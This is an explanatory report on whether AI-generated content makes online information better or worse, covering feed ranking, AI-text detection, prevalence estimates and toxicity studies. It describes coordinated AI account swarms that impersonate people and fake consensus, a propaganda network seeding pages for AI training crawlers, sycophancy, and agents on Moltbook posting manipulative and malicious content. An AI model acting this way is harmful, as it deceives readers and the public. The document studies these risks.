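# Is AI-generated content making online information better or worse?

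## What is being compared, and what better or worse could mean

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Their output began to spread across the web and social platforms after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model had written, or helped to write, roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, flagged over 18% of the social media posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn.

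People disagree sharply about whether AI-generated content makes online information better or worse. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount comes from people measuring different things.

AI-generated content is material that a model produced, with little or no human rewriting. AI-assisted content is human work that a model has edited, extended or partly written. The distinction isn't always clear. Someone who types three facts into a chatbot and posts the output has posted AI-generated content, even though a person supplied the facts and wanted to share them. "AI slop" is a popular insult for mass-produced AI content of low quality. Because low quality is part of its definition, the term isn't much use for finding out whether AI content is bad.

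### The path of a post

Suppose a post complains about a town's plan to cut a bus route. A resident may have written every word herself, or she may have written a draft and asked a chatbot to tidy it. Or the account may be run by a script that published forty such complaints that day, each about a different town's buses and all written by a model from the same standing instruction.

What happens next depends on the platform's ranking system, the software that decides which posts to show to whom and in what order. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reported, and the description that X (2026) updated in May lays out the steps. When a reader opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from two places: recent posts by accounts she follows, and posts from everywhere else that resemble what she has engaged with before. It drops duplicates,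 old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from authors she has blocked. Then a model related to X's chatbot Grok estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that she will take each of fifteen actions. She might like it, reply, repost it or linger on it; she might also mute the author or report the post. The basic score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

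Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After some adjustments, the highest-scoring posts go into the feed if they pass a last check for things like spam and gore.

None of the fifteen actions is a judgment of whether the post is true or whether a person wrote it. Furious and grateful replies both count as replies. One of the adjustments lowers the scores of an author who appears repeatedly, which would presumably limit one account posting forty times, but not forty accounts posting once each.

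If the reader replies to the bus post, her reply joins the engagement history that the model uses to predict her next reactions. The author sees the engagement numbers too, and so does whoever runs the script, who can ask for more of whatever did well.

Engagement here means recorded likes, comments, shares and views. It often reflects approval, but people also share things to complain about them.

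### Toxic, misleading, well-behaved

Toxicity is about manners. Perspective API is a service that scores comments automatically, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives the standard definition: a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and "likely to make someone leave a discussion." (The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so later studies will need another yardstick.)

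A post is misleading if it is false or its framing creates a false impression, whatever its author intended. Toxicity is a separate property. A courteous post that captions a genuine photograph of an empty bus, taken at five in the morning, as if it showed rush hour would score near zero for toxicity. A resident who calls the transport committee a pack of idiots may have every figure right. So a finding that AI posts are more polite is very little evidence of whether they are more accurate.

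Guardrails are the training, instructions and filters that developers use to keep a model from producing harmful output. Model character is the stable tone, values and habits that training gives a model across many requests. The journalist Dylan Matthews describes roughly the same idea in *Pro-social media* when he writes of "important differences in temperament" between the leading models. Guardrails matter most when someone asks for something harmful, while character also affects other requests, including routine ones like the request about buses.

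### Three questions

With those terms in hand, "is AI making things worse?" splits into three questions.

**Is an AI-generated post worse than a human-written one?** Researchers can test this by scoring AI and human posts on similar subjects for toxicity or falsehood.

**Does AI raise people's total exposure to bad content?** Exposure is the number of times people see a given kind of content, not the number of items that exist. To answer this question, we need to know the quality of the average AI post, how many there are, how many people see them, and what those people would have seen otherwise.

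**Does AI change how humans write, trust and take part?** People might copy AI's writing style, stop believing what they read, or give up posting because all the replies seem to come from machines. Inspecting the AI posts on a platform could miss these effects, since they can occur even when nothing is wrong with any individual post.

Even careful work can confuse how much false information people encounter with how much is on the web. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed US adults, and most agreed that they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread. To test this belief, the researchers took monthly samples of newly archived web pages, had people fact-check claims from them, and compared each month's level of AI text with its rate of refuted claims. They found no significant correlation (ρ = −0.19, p = 0.27). But the sample gives every page equal weight, regardless of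 how many people read it. Respondents could therefore be encountering more false information even if the rate of false claims across the web did not rise with AI text.

### Counting exposure

Large platforms already count views when they measure harm. Content causes harm "by being seen," as Facebook (2019) put it, and some posts go viral while others sit unread for years. YouTube does something similar. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it takes a sample of views, sends the videos behind them to reviewers, and estimates what percentage of views went to videos that broke its rules. (A warning about vocabulary: Facebook calls its measure "prevalence." In research on AI text, prevalence usually means the share of items that a model wrote or helped to write, which is a different quantity.)

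The accounting fits on one line. For each source of content, multiply the number of items by the share that is harmful and by the views per item, then add up the sources:

harmful exposure = Σ over sources (items × harmful share × views per item)

In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 human posts, 5% of them are toxic, and each post gets 100 views. That makes 1,000 × 0.05 × 100 = 5,000 views of toxic posts.

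Next, 500 AI posts are added. Only 2% are toxic, and each gets 120 views, slightly more than a human post. They add 500 × 0.02 × 120 = 1,200 toxic views. If the human posts keep all their views, total toxic views rise to 6,200, even though AI posts are less than half as likely as human posts to be toxic.

But the human posts may not keep all their views. Suppose total views stay at the original 100,000 instead of rising to 160,000. If every post loses the same proportion, each keeps 62.5% of its views, and toxic views come to 6,200 × 0.625 = 3,875. Exposure has then fallen by more than a fifth, even though the posts are the same.

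| Scenario | Views of human posts | Views of AI posts | Toxic views | Toxic share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts only | 100,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| AI posts added, attention grows | 100,000 | 60,000 | 6,200 | 3.9% |
| AI posts added, attention fixed | 62,500 | 37,500 | 3,875 | 3.9% |
| Attention fixed, only civil human posts lose views | 62,500 | 37,500 | 5,750 | 5.8% |

So the verdict turns on whether AI posts add to human posts or displace them. With these numbers the break-even point is about 129,000 total views: if attention grows by less than 29%, toxic exposure falls. (The toxic *share* of views falls either way, so someone who measures shares and someone who measures totals can disagree while looking at the same platform.)

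The simple formula assumes that a source's harmful posts get as many views as its harmless ones. The last row of the table shows what happens if toxic human posts keep their audience, because those are the posts people react to, and civil human posts lose all the views that go to AI posts. Toxic views then rise to 5,750 even though total attention hasn't changed, so the result depends on which human posts the AI posts displace.

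Human behavior can also change the result. In the earlier case, where attention is fixed and every post loses the same proportion, the gain disappears if the toxic share of human posts rises from 5% to 6.8%. That might happen if civil posters got fed up and left.

Hours in the day are limited, which makes displacement more likely, but an absorbing feed can take time from television or sleep. For politics, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news however much AI there is, so exposure may not grow along with supply. That prediction might not apply to recipes or celebrity gossip.

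The formula also treats all views alike, regardless of who sees the content or how it affects them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) recounts that just 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that there were no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. The formula also counts only harm, so if the AI posts taught people something true, that benefit would have to be counted separately.

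### The case for worse and the case for better

Schroeder and colleagues also make the pessimistic case. They worry about "swarms", sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human oversight. Models make falsehoods easy to produce, and they cite evidence that readers rate those falsehoods as more human-like than ones written by people. A swarm could also fake agreement. People tend to take their opinions from their peers, and a crowd's judgment is only useful if its members judge independently, so a thousand accounts run by one operator would mislead even a sensible reader. Meanwhile, spam makes human conversation harder to find, people learn that much of what they read may be synthetic, trust drops, and some people retreat into private groups.

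A comparison of single posts would miss much of this harm. Each message from a swarm could be polite and even true, but the swarm would still mislead readers about how many people were behind the messages.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content, and they mention forces that work against them, such as growing public skepticism and renewed interest in accountable journalism. So far the most dramatic fears have not come true, at least in the United States. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, quotes a field report from Harvard's Ash Center that, as of late October, had found no standout cases of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters in the 2026 midterms. This is reassuring about deepfakes but weaker evidence about swarms, since a good swarm would be hard to notice.

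The best-known optimist is probably the philosopher Dan Williams. Williams thinks social media moved influence from experts to the public, with all the public's biases, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion." Roper (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* The proposed mechanism, as Hvylya summarizes it, is that social media rewarded division and negativity, while developers build models to give accurate, balanced answers in line with expert opinion.

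Williams builds on Matthews, who argues that models bring people's pictures of reality closer together because, absent special instructions, a model behaves much the same way for everyone. Models also make false claims easier to correct. After an immigration agent shot a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and its answer, that she had not, displeased many of the conservatives in the thread. Some systematic evidence also supports this view. The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots and found that all of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. Matthews's main doubt is sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answers they want, because a model that confirmed each user's delusions would drive people's pictures of reality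 apart.

These two cases are mostly about different material, so both could easily be right. Williams and Matthews have in mind the answers people get when they knowingly ask a model a question, while Schroeder and colleagues have in mind unsolicited posts from accounts posing as people.

They do conflict on two points. The first is the idea of sending friendly swarms to fight malicious ones. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would compete on equal terms, since platforms often reward outrage and well-meaning operators can't use deception or impersonation. The second is the models' training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda," which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them for training. If that works at scale, the chatbots people consult as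 experts will start repeating the propaganda.

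## How AI content is identified and how much of it there is

To compare AI posts with human posts, researchers first have to tell them apart. Authors rarely disclose that they used a model, so most studies of text rely on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, or how much of it.

### How text detectors work

Some detectors are trained classifiers. Developers collect human texts, have models edit them or write counterparts, and train a program to distinguish the versions. The company Pangram sells a detector of this kind. It also worked with outside researchers on EditLens, a free one that some studies call "Open Pangram." As Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity*, EditLens gives each text a probability for each of four classes, from human-written (class 0) to AI-generated (class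 3). The score is the expected class, divided by three so that it runs from 0 to 1:

score = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃) / 3

Vocabulary is one clue to AI use. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that the word "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

Researchers cut the scale in different places. That paper treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated and everything between as AI-edited. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, researchers counted any web page that scored 0.2 or more. The best cut-off presumably depends on the material. When Wu and colleagues scored 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, the average was 0.390, high enough to count as AI-edited under either scheme. (People were apparently writing a bit like chatbots on LinkedIn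 before there were chatbots.)

Other detectors need no examples of AI writing. They use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's words are according to a language model:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and L is the number of them. Models tend to pick words that other models also rate as likely, so low perplexity suggests a machine author. But perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The perplexity of the response was well above the average for human writing, because any text combining those two subjects is improbable when the prompt isn't taken into account.

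Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. At each point in the text, it compares the two models' predictions for the next token and calculates how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. The average is the cross-perplexity, a baseline for how improbable a machine's own choices would look in that context. The Binoculars score is a ratio:

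Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity

A low score means the words are about as predictable as a machine's would be, given the strange subject. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI text. In 2024, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output in several collections while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts.

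That performance hasn't lasted. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) used Binoculars to find websites whose prose is mostly machine-generated. In 2025, their method worked well on sites they had made with the AI site builder Wix. In September 2026, after Wix overhauled its builder, they made 67 more sites, and the method caught none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly sorted all 1,320 pages in their test, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Deliberately disguised text is even harder to detect.

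### Short posts, images and video

Both kinds of detector add up weak evidence from many words, so they are less reliable on short posts. Some short texts also have only a few natural wordings. If a person and a chatbot both write "Congratulations on the new job!", a detector can't tell the two messages apart from their text.

In a test cited by He and Govindan, Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts that were 256 tokens long and 20% of those that were 128 tokens long. It also wrongly flags short human texts more often than long ones. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars on English web pages from before 2022. It wrongly flagged 1.3% of pages with at least 1,800 characters and 6.9% of those with 500 to 900.

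Researchers usually leave out short posts. Wu and colleagues excluded posts under 50 words, which removed 29% of their LinkedIn posts, and the loss would presumably be greater on platforms where people write less. Judging many texts from the same source together is a partial remedy. A method by He and Govindan missed 15.2% of AI-dominated sites when it used one page per site, but only 1.5% when it used fifteen. A similar approach might work for accounts that post a lot.

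Some programs try to detect AI-generated images and video by inspecting the pictures themselves, and Dolezal and colleagues mention a common belief that these programs are more accurate than text detectors. A picture can also come with evidence that plain text lacks. The uploader or the platform may label it as AI-generated, or the file may carry provenance data, a signed record of how it was made (C2PA is the best-known standard). On X, some Community Notes point out that a picture is AI-generated. These notes are corrections written by users, and X displays them when raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

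All three methods have gaps. Uploaders can ignore labeling rules, a screenshot does not preserve provenance data, and people have little reason to write a note about a harmless AI picture of a sunset. A count of AI images based on notes will therefore miss a great many, and those it finds will be more misleading than AI images in general.

### From flagged posts to true prevalence

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts it catches, and its specificity is the share of human texts it correctly clears. The posts it flags are a mixture of real catches and false alarms:

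flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction formula:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Wu and colleagues supply most of what we need to try this on LinkedIn. EditLens put 23.16% of posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in its top class, "AI-generated." It also put 6.56% of the pre-ChatGPT posts there, and those must be false alarms, so specificity is 93.44%. Suppose that sensitivity is 90%. Then:

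(0.2316 + 0.9344 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.9344 − 1) = 0.1660 / 0.8344 ≈ 20%

The estimate depends on an assumed sensitivity of 90%. Visokay and colleagues found that the same model, with a different cut-off, caught only 72% of AI texts in one collection it had not trained on. If it caught 72% of AI posts on LinkedIn, the estimate would be about 25%. The calculation also assumes that EditLens wrongly flags new human posts as often as old ones.

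It also covers only the top class. The two middle classes, which are supposed to capture lighter AI involvement, held about 62% of the recent posts but also about 52% of the old ones, so a middle score on LinkedIn is poor evidence that anyone used AI.

An estimate of how many posts in a group are AI-generated can be accurate even when many individual posts are misclassified. If the detector caught 90% of AI posts, about 23% of the flagged LinkedIn posts would be human-written. That share rises as AI text gets rarer. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are AI-dominated, and a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others would still be wrong about roughly one flagged site in six. These errors are a reason for caution about accusing particular people. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story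 under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

Detection errors also affect comparisons between AI posts and human posts. Random errors put some posts in the wrong group, making the two groups look more alike than they are. Errors may also follow a pattern. If a detector tends to flag smooth, cheerful human prose, researchers who rely on it will find that AI posts are smooth and cheerful, partly because of how the detector picked them.

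### A quarter of web pages

The most thorough count of AI text on the web so far is by Visokay and colleagues, from October 2026. They drew 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. The pages came from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. They counted a page if a model had generated or revised its text, so their figures include AI-assisted writing.

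Random sampling would have turned up few pages from the most prominent sites, so they first sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for domains with links from many other well-linked domains. They then sampled domains within each tier, taking all of the about 900 domains in the top tier, and sampled pages from each chosen domain.

They ran EditLens on every page and Binoculars on the pages containing English. To measure false alarms, they used snapshots from before 2022, which they assumed contained almost no AI text. EditLens flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, often apparently because of a site's template rather than its prose. As a check, they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. They measured sensitivity on texts of known origin.

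The researchers then used a Bayesian model in place of the correction formula to account for uncertainty in the error rates. The model started from a range of plausible values for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and gave more weight to the combinations that fit the observed flags. It allowed false-alarm rates to differ by language, page length, type of domain and tier. The researchers then weighted each group of pages by its actual share of the archive.

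The estimated share for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has risen faster over time, by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. When a detector flags more pages each year, either there is more AI text or the detector is making more false alarms, and the recent pages have no labels showing which were written by AI. Visokay and colleagues assumed that error rates changed once, after 2021. Under that assumption, reasonable variations of the model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they let the false-alarm rate drift from snapshot to snapshot in a small pilot, the final figure ranged from 9% to 22%.

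The second detector helps less than one might hope. On the latest snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that EditLens flagged, so the estimate rests mostly on EditLens. Still, false alarms probably don't explain most of the growth. He and Govindan, using Binoculars alone, found that AI-dominated sites rose from 2.0% of the sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in early 2025. (Their figure then fell to 20.9% for early 2026, perhaps because of the newer models that Binoculars misses.)

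### AI text at the edge of the web

AI text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages in the most central tier contain it, compared with 27.5% in the least central. The top tier includes the sites of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The bottom tiers are small-business and personal sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The gap barely shrinks after adjusting for language, page length and type of domain.

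The two least central tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, but they also contain 70% of the pages.

The estimate also varies by domain and language. It is 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages, and 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The 17.0% figure is uncertain because EditLens caught only 36% of the non-English AI texts in testing, and variations of the model produce estimates from 13% to 18%.

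How much AI text people see depends as much on where it is as on how much there is. If people followed links at random, they would see less AI text than the 24% suggests, because they would spend more time on central sites, where it is less common. But people also use search engines. He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing in 2025, and for 44% of them, at least one of the top ten results pointed to an AI-dominated site. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. So search can lead people to a page even if it is obscure in the link network.

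### A stock and a flow

Dolezal and colleagues' figure of 35% for mid-2025 and Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% a year later can both be right, because Dolezal and colleagues counted only newly published websites, while Visokay and colleagues counted everything in the archive, including pages from long before ChatGPT. If half the pages in a snapshot are that old and 40% of the rest contain AI text, the share for the whole snapshot is only 20%.

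An independent count shows the same thing within one sample. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran EditLens on 10,000 English pages from July 2026. It flagged 10% of all the pages, but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

| Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text | Corrected for detector errors? |
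|---|---|---|---|
| All pages with 500 or more characters | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| English-only pages with 500 or more characters | August 2026 | 33% | Yes |
| All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |

Pew's 10% and the 33% figure both describe a stock of English pages, so old pages can't explain the gap between them. The gap arises partly because Pew did not restrict its sample to pages with substantial text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that EditLens would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they dropped their own length rule and analyzed each page whole, which would close much of the gap. The rest may come from different cut-offs and from the lack of a correction for AI text that the detector missed.

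Every figure in the table also depends on a detector from Pangram, so the agreement between the two 35% figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

Visokay and colleagues cite a finding by the firm Graphite that AI's share of new English articles stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if that share remains steady, AI's share of the whole web will grow as new pages are added and old ones disappear.

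### Social platforms

None of this covers social media, much of which is behind logins or inside apps that Common Crawl can't reach. Most platform-wide figures come from GPTZero and Pangram, two companies that sell AI detectors. Both use posts that people scanned with the companies' browser extensions.

GPTZero's 42% for LinkedIn is far above its figures for other platforms. Cui reports that it flagged 25% of scanned posts on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube from July to October 2026. It flagged longer posts more often, including 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000 characters.

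Pangram's figures are from a few months earlier. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analyzed about a million posts longer than 50 words, collected since late April from users who agreed to share their data. Pangram classified 13.8% as fully AI-generated. Among posts longer than 250 words the figure was 26%, and on LinkedIn it was over 40%. On X, 24% of the long posts known as articles were fully AI-generated and another 23% mixed human and AI writing.

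A platform's average AI share depends heavily on which posts are counted. Reddit's was 4.4%, including mixed posts, but 72% of the Reddit items were replies, nearly all written by people. Among posts that started a thread, the AI share was 11.6%.

Pangram and GPTZero both find the most AI text on LinkedIn and some of the least on Reddit, but they agree less on the amounts. LinkedIn supplied a third of Pangram's items and 62% of its AI content, which implies that Pangram flagged roughly a quarter of what it scanned there, well below GPTZero's 42%. The corrected estimate from Wu and colleagues' data is 20% to 25%, for a slightly earlier period. AI use may have grown since then, but the samples also differ in text length and in their mix of posts and replies.

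Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, and their users are not typical. People who install an AI detector may have feeds unusually full of AI text, or may have already muted the accounts that post the most of it, so it's hard to say whether these samples overstate or understate how common it is. One advantage over a web archive is that every post in these samples appeared in somebody's feed. But both companies count each post once, however many people saw it, so their figures measure prevalence rather than exposure.

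There seems to be no comparable figure for images and video. Dolezal and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that web-scale counts were urgently needed.

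## Toxicity of AI posts and human posts

When researchers score AI and human text for toxicity in the same way, the AI text is usually less toxic, often by a wide margin. But most of this evidence comes from laboratory imitations of social media, or from platforms where AI agents post to each other. In one large study of such a platform, researchers classified over a quarter of the content as toxic, manipulative or malicious. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies count different things.

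### How toxicity scores work

Perspective API is a classifier trained on comments that people had rated. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, which roughly represents the percentage of readers who would find the text toxic, according to *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024). A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten readers would find it toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a crude insult and a death threat could both score close to 1.

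Many researchers instead use Detoxify, a free set of classifiers built on BERT-type models, language models that sort text rather than write it. Others give a chatbot-style model a list of definitions and ask it to put each post in a category. This method can cover things that ordinary toxicity classifiers weren't built to find, such as manipulation, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers word the definitions.

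Researchers either average the toxicity scores or count the posts that score above a cut-off. The cut-offs vary a lot. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, call a post toxic if its Perspective score is above 0.5. *ShareChat* (2025), which examines real conversations with chatbots, uses a cut-off of 0.1 on Detoxify.

An average toxicity score also doesn't show how many comments are toxic. Suppose that nine comments score 0.02 and a tenth scores 0.9. The mean is 0.108, and one comment in ten is toxic at a cut-off of either 0.1 or 0.5. If all ten comments scored 0.108, the mean would be the same, but all of them would be toxic at a cut-off of 0.1 and none at 0.5. Anyone who wants to estimate people's exposure to toxic posts therefore needs the share of posts above some cut-off.

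Toxicity scores can also be misleading. If the resident who is angry about her bus route writes "What a triumph, Gran can now enjoy a two-mile walk to the clinic," a classifier may well fail to detect the hostility because the words are pleasant. If she swears while praising the driver, it may wrongly label the post hostile. A courteous argument that some group of people should lose the vote could score lower than either post.

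Topic can also affect toxicity scores. Classifiers learn from examples, so they may treat a word that often appears in abuse as a sign of abuse, even when the writer is reporting or condemning it. Some subjects also attract more insults, so a comparison between AI posts about gardening and human posts about elections would mostly measure the difference in topic. Perspective works best in English, which is why *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an early study of AI agents on a social network, used a second classifier for Chinese.

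These errors probably don't affect AI and human text equally. People often swear affectionately, while chatbots rarely do unless asked. A classifier that gives swearing a lot of weight will therefore tend to exaggerate how much less toxic AI posts are than human posts.

### Models imitating people

One way to compare tone is to show a model a real post and ask it to reply as a particular person would. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) did this with replies from X, Bluesky and the Reddit community r/politics. It used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Each prompt asked for a one-sentence reply and included a description of the person's interests and style, which GPT-4o had written from that person's earlier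 replies.

The researchers then trained a BERT classifier to tell the imitations from real replies. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50% for guessing.

To find out what distinguished the models' posts from human posts, they measured features such as word count, emoji, sentiment and toxicity. They scored toxicity with toxic-bert, a classifier by the developer of Detoxify. They then trained a random forest on these features. A random forest combines many simple decision trees, and researchers can check how much it relies on each feature. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms.

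Pagan and colleagues also tried to make the imitations more convincing. Adding ten of the person's own replies to the prompt helped, as did adding relevant posts from the person's history. With the best set-ups, the BERT classifier's accuracy fell by roughly ten percentage points. But on X and Reddit, toxicity became more important for telling AI text from human text, moving into the top three features. Apparently the models could copy a person's hashtags and emoji from examples more easily than the person's level of toxicity.

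Feature importance shows that toxicity scores help separate AI replies from human ones, but not which group scores higher, and Pagan and colleagues report no averages. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes a similar experiment that suggests an answer. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. When models imitated those users without seeing any of their tweets, only a small fraction of the models' replies were toxic. The models produced more toxic replies when the prompt included toxic tweets.

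Pagan and colleagues also compared base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned ones, trained further to follow requests and behave acceptably. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to tell from people. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to tell from people than much smaller models. This fits the theory that the extra training, rather than any lack of ability, keeps models from sounding like people on X. But it's weak evidence about toxicity in particular, because long words could also make an instruction-tuned model easy to spot.

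### AI threads and the human originals

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) provides the numbers that Pagan and colleagues leave out. The researchers took 120 Reddit posts, 30 each from technology, gaming, relationships and entertainment. People had written 48,315 comments under those posts, all before ChatGPT was widely used. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 write new discussions under the same posts.

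Each simulated discussion ran for fifteen rounds. In every round, one agent read the whole thread so far, chose something to reply to and added a comment. The researchers ran each discussion four times, starting with 0, 5, 15 or 25 of the real human comments. Each type of agent wrote 7,200 comments in total.

There were three types of agents. The generic agents had no personal details. The persona agents each had an age group, a gender, a writing style and five sample comments by real Reddit users who wrote in that style. The third type used the same personas but gave more turns to groups that post less in a given domain, such as women in gaming.

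| Average per thread | Human | Generic AI | Persona AI | Persona AI, underrepresented groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Detoxify) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Sentiment (VADER, higher is more positive) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 | 37 |

The AI comments scored between a quarter and a third as high on toxicity as the human comments. Giving the agents personas made their comments almost exactly as long as human ones and brought sentiment about halfway to the human level, but barely changed toxicity. Letting the agents read more human conversation first also had little effect. Generic agents that started with 25 human comments scored 0.012 higher on toxicity than those that started with none, while the overall gap between generic agents and humans was 0.080.

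This is a good design for comparing how civil AI and people are by default, since both were responding to the same posts. Neither a difference in starting topics nor hidden AI text among the human comments can explain the gap. The human toxicity figure may be too low, because the researchers collected the full threads long after people had written them and presumably missed any abuse that moderators had already deleted.

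Other features of the study may exaggerate the difference. The sample included only threads with at least 50 human comments, and busy threads may be more heated than quiet ones. In gaming, one of the human writing styles stood out for its profanity, some of which was probably friendly. The results are also means, so we can't tell from them how many comments a reader would have found toxic.

The bigger limitation is that no operator told the agents to harass anyone, and the agents had no history with each other. The results describe what GPT-5.2 writes when someone asks it to join a discussion about a video game, so they don't show what it would write for a person with a grudge.

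### Two pictures of Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a Reddit-like site whose accounts belong to AI agents. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and the agents check the site on a schedule and post or reply. People can also post through agent accounts, so the site's posts aren't a pure sample of AI writing.

Studies of Moltbook appear to disagree about how toxic it is. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) rates 27.6% of Moltbook's posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Chakraborty and colleagues find it far less toxic than human Reddit, with a mean Detoxify score of 0.013 against 0.108.

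Most of the disagreement disappears when the 27.6% is split into its parts:

- **Toxic**, which covers insults, harassment and hate speech: 3.1%.
- **Manipulative**, which covers things like love-bombing, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and anti-human rhetoric: 17.3%.
- **Malicious**, which covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse: 7.2%.

Only about one in nine flagged items was toxic in the usual sense. A friendly message inviting other agents to install a password-stealing program would count towards the 27.6%, but Detoxify would probably not rate it as toxic.

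*When Agents Talk* (2026), a 10a Labs study looking for security risks, used almost the same categories as the first study and flagged 18.3% of 228,684 posts. It rated 3.7% as toxic, 12.9% as manipulative and 1.5% as malicious. The two studies' toxicity figures are fairly close, but one malice figure is nearly five times the other.

The raters may account for some of that. Two human experts labeled 44,376 posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues extended those labels to 2.5 million posts and comments using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They found 20 typical points for each label and gave each new item the label of the nearest point.

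Closeness in meaning partly reflects closeness in topic, so a warning about a cryptocurrency scam may be measured as close to the scam itself. The results for politics look especially suspicious. The method rated only 0.22% of political items as safe, about half as "edgy" (a milder category that doesn't count towards the 27.6%), and 36% as toxic. Even if Moltbook's political threads are unpleasant, it's hard to believe that only one item in 450 was harmless.

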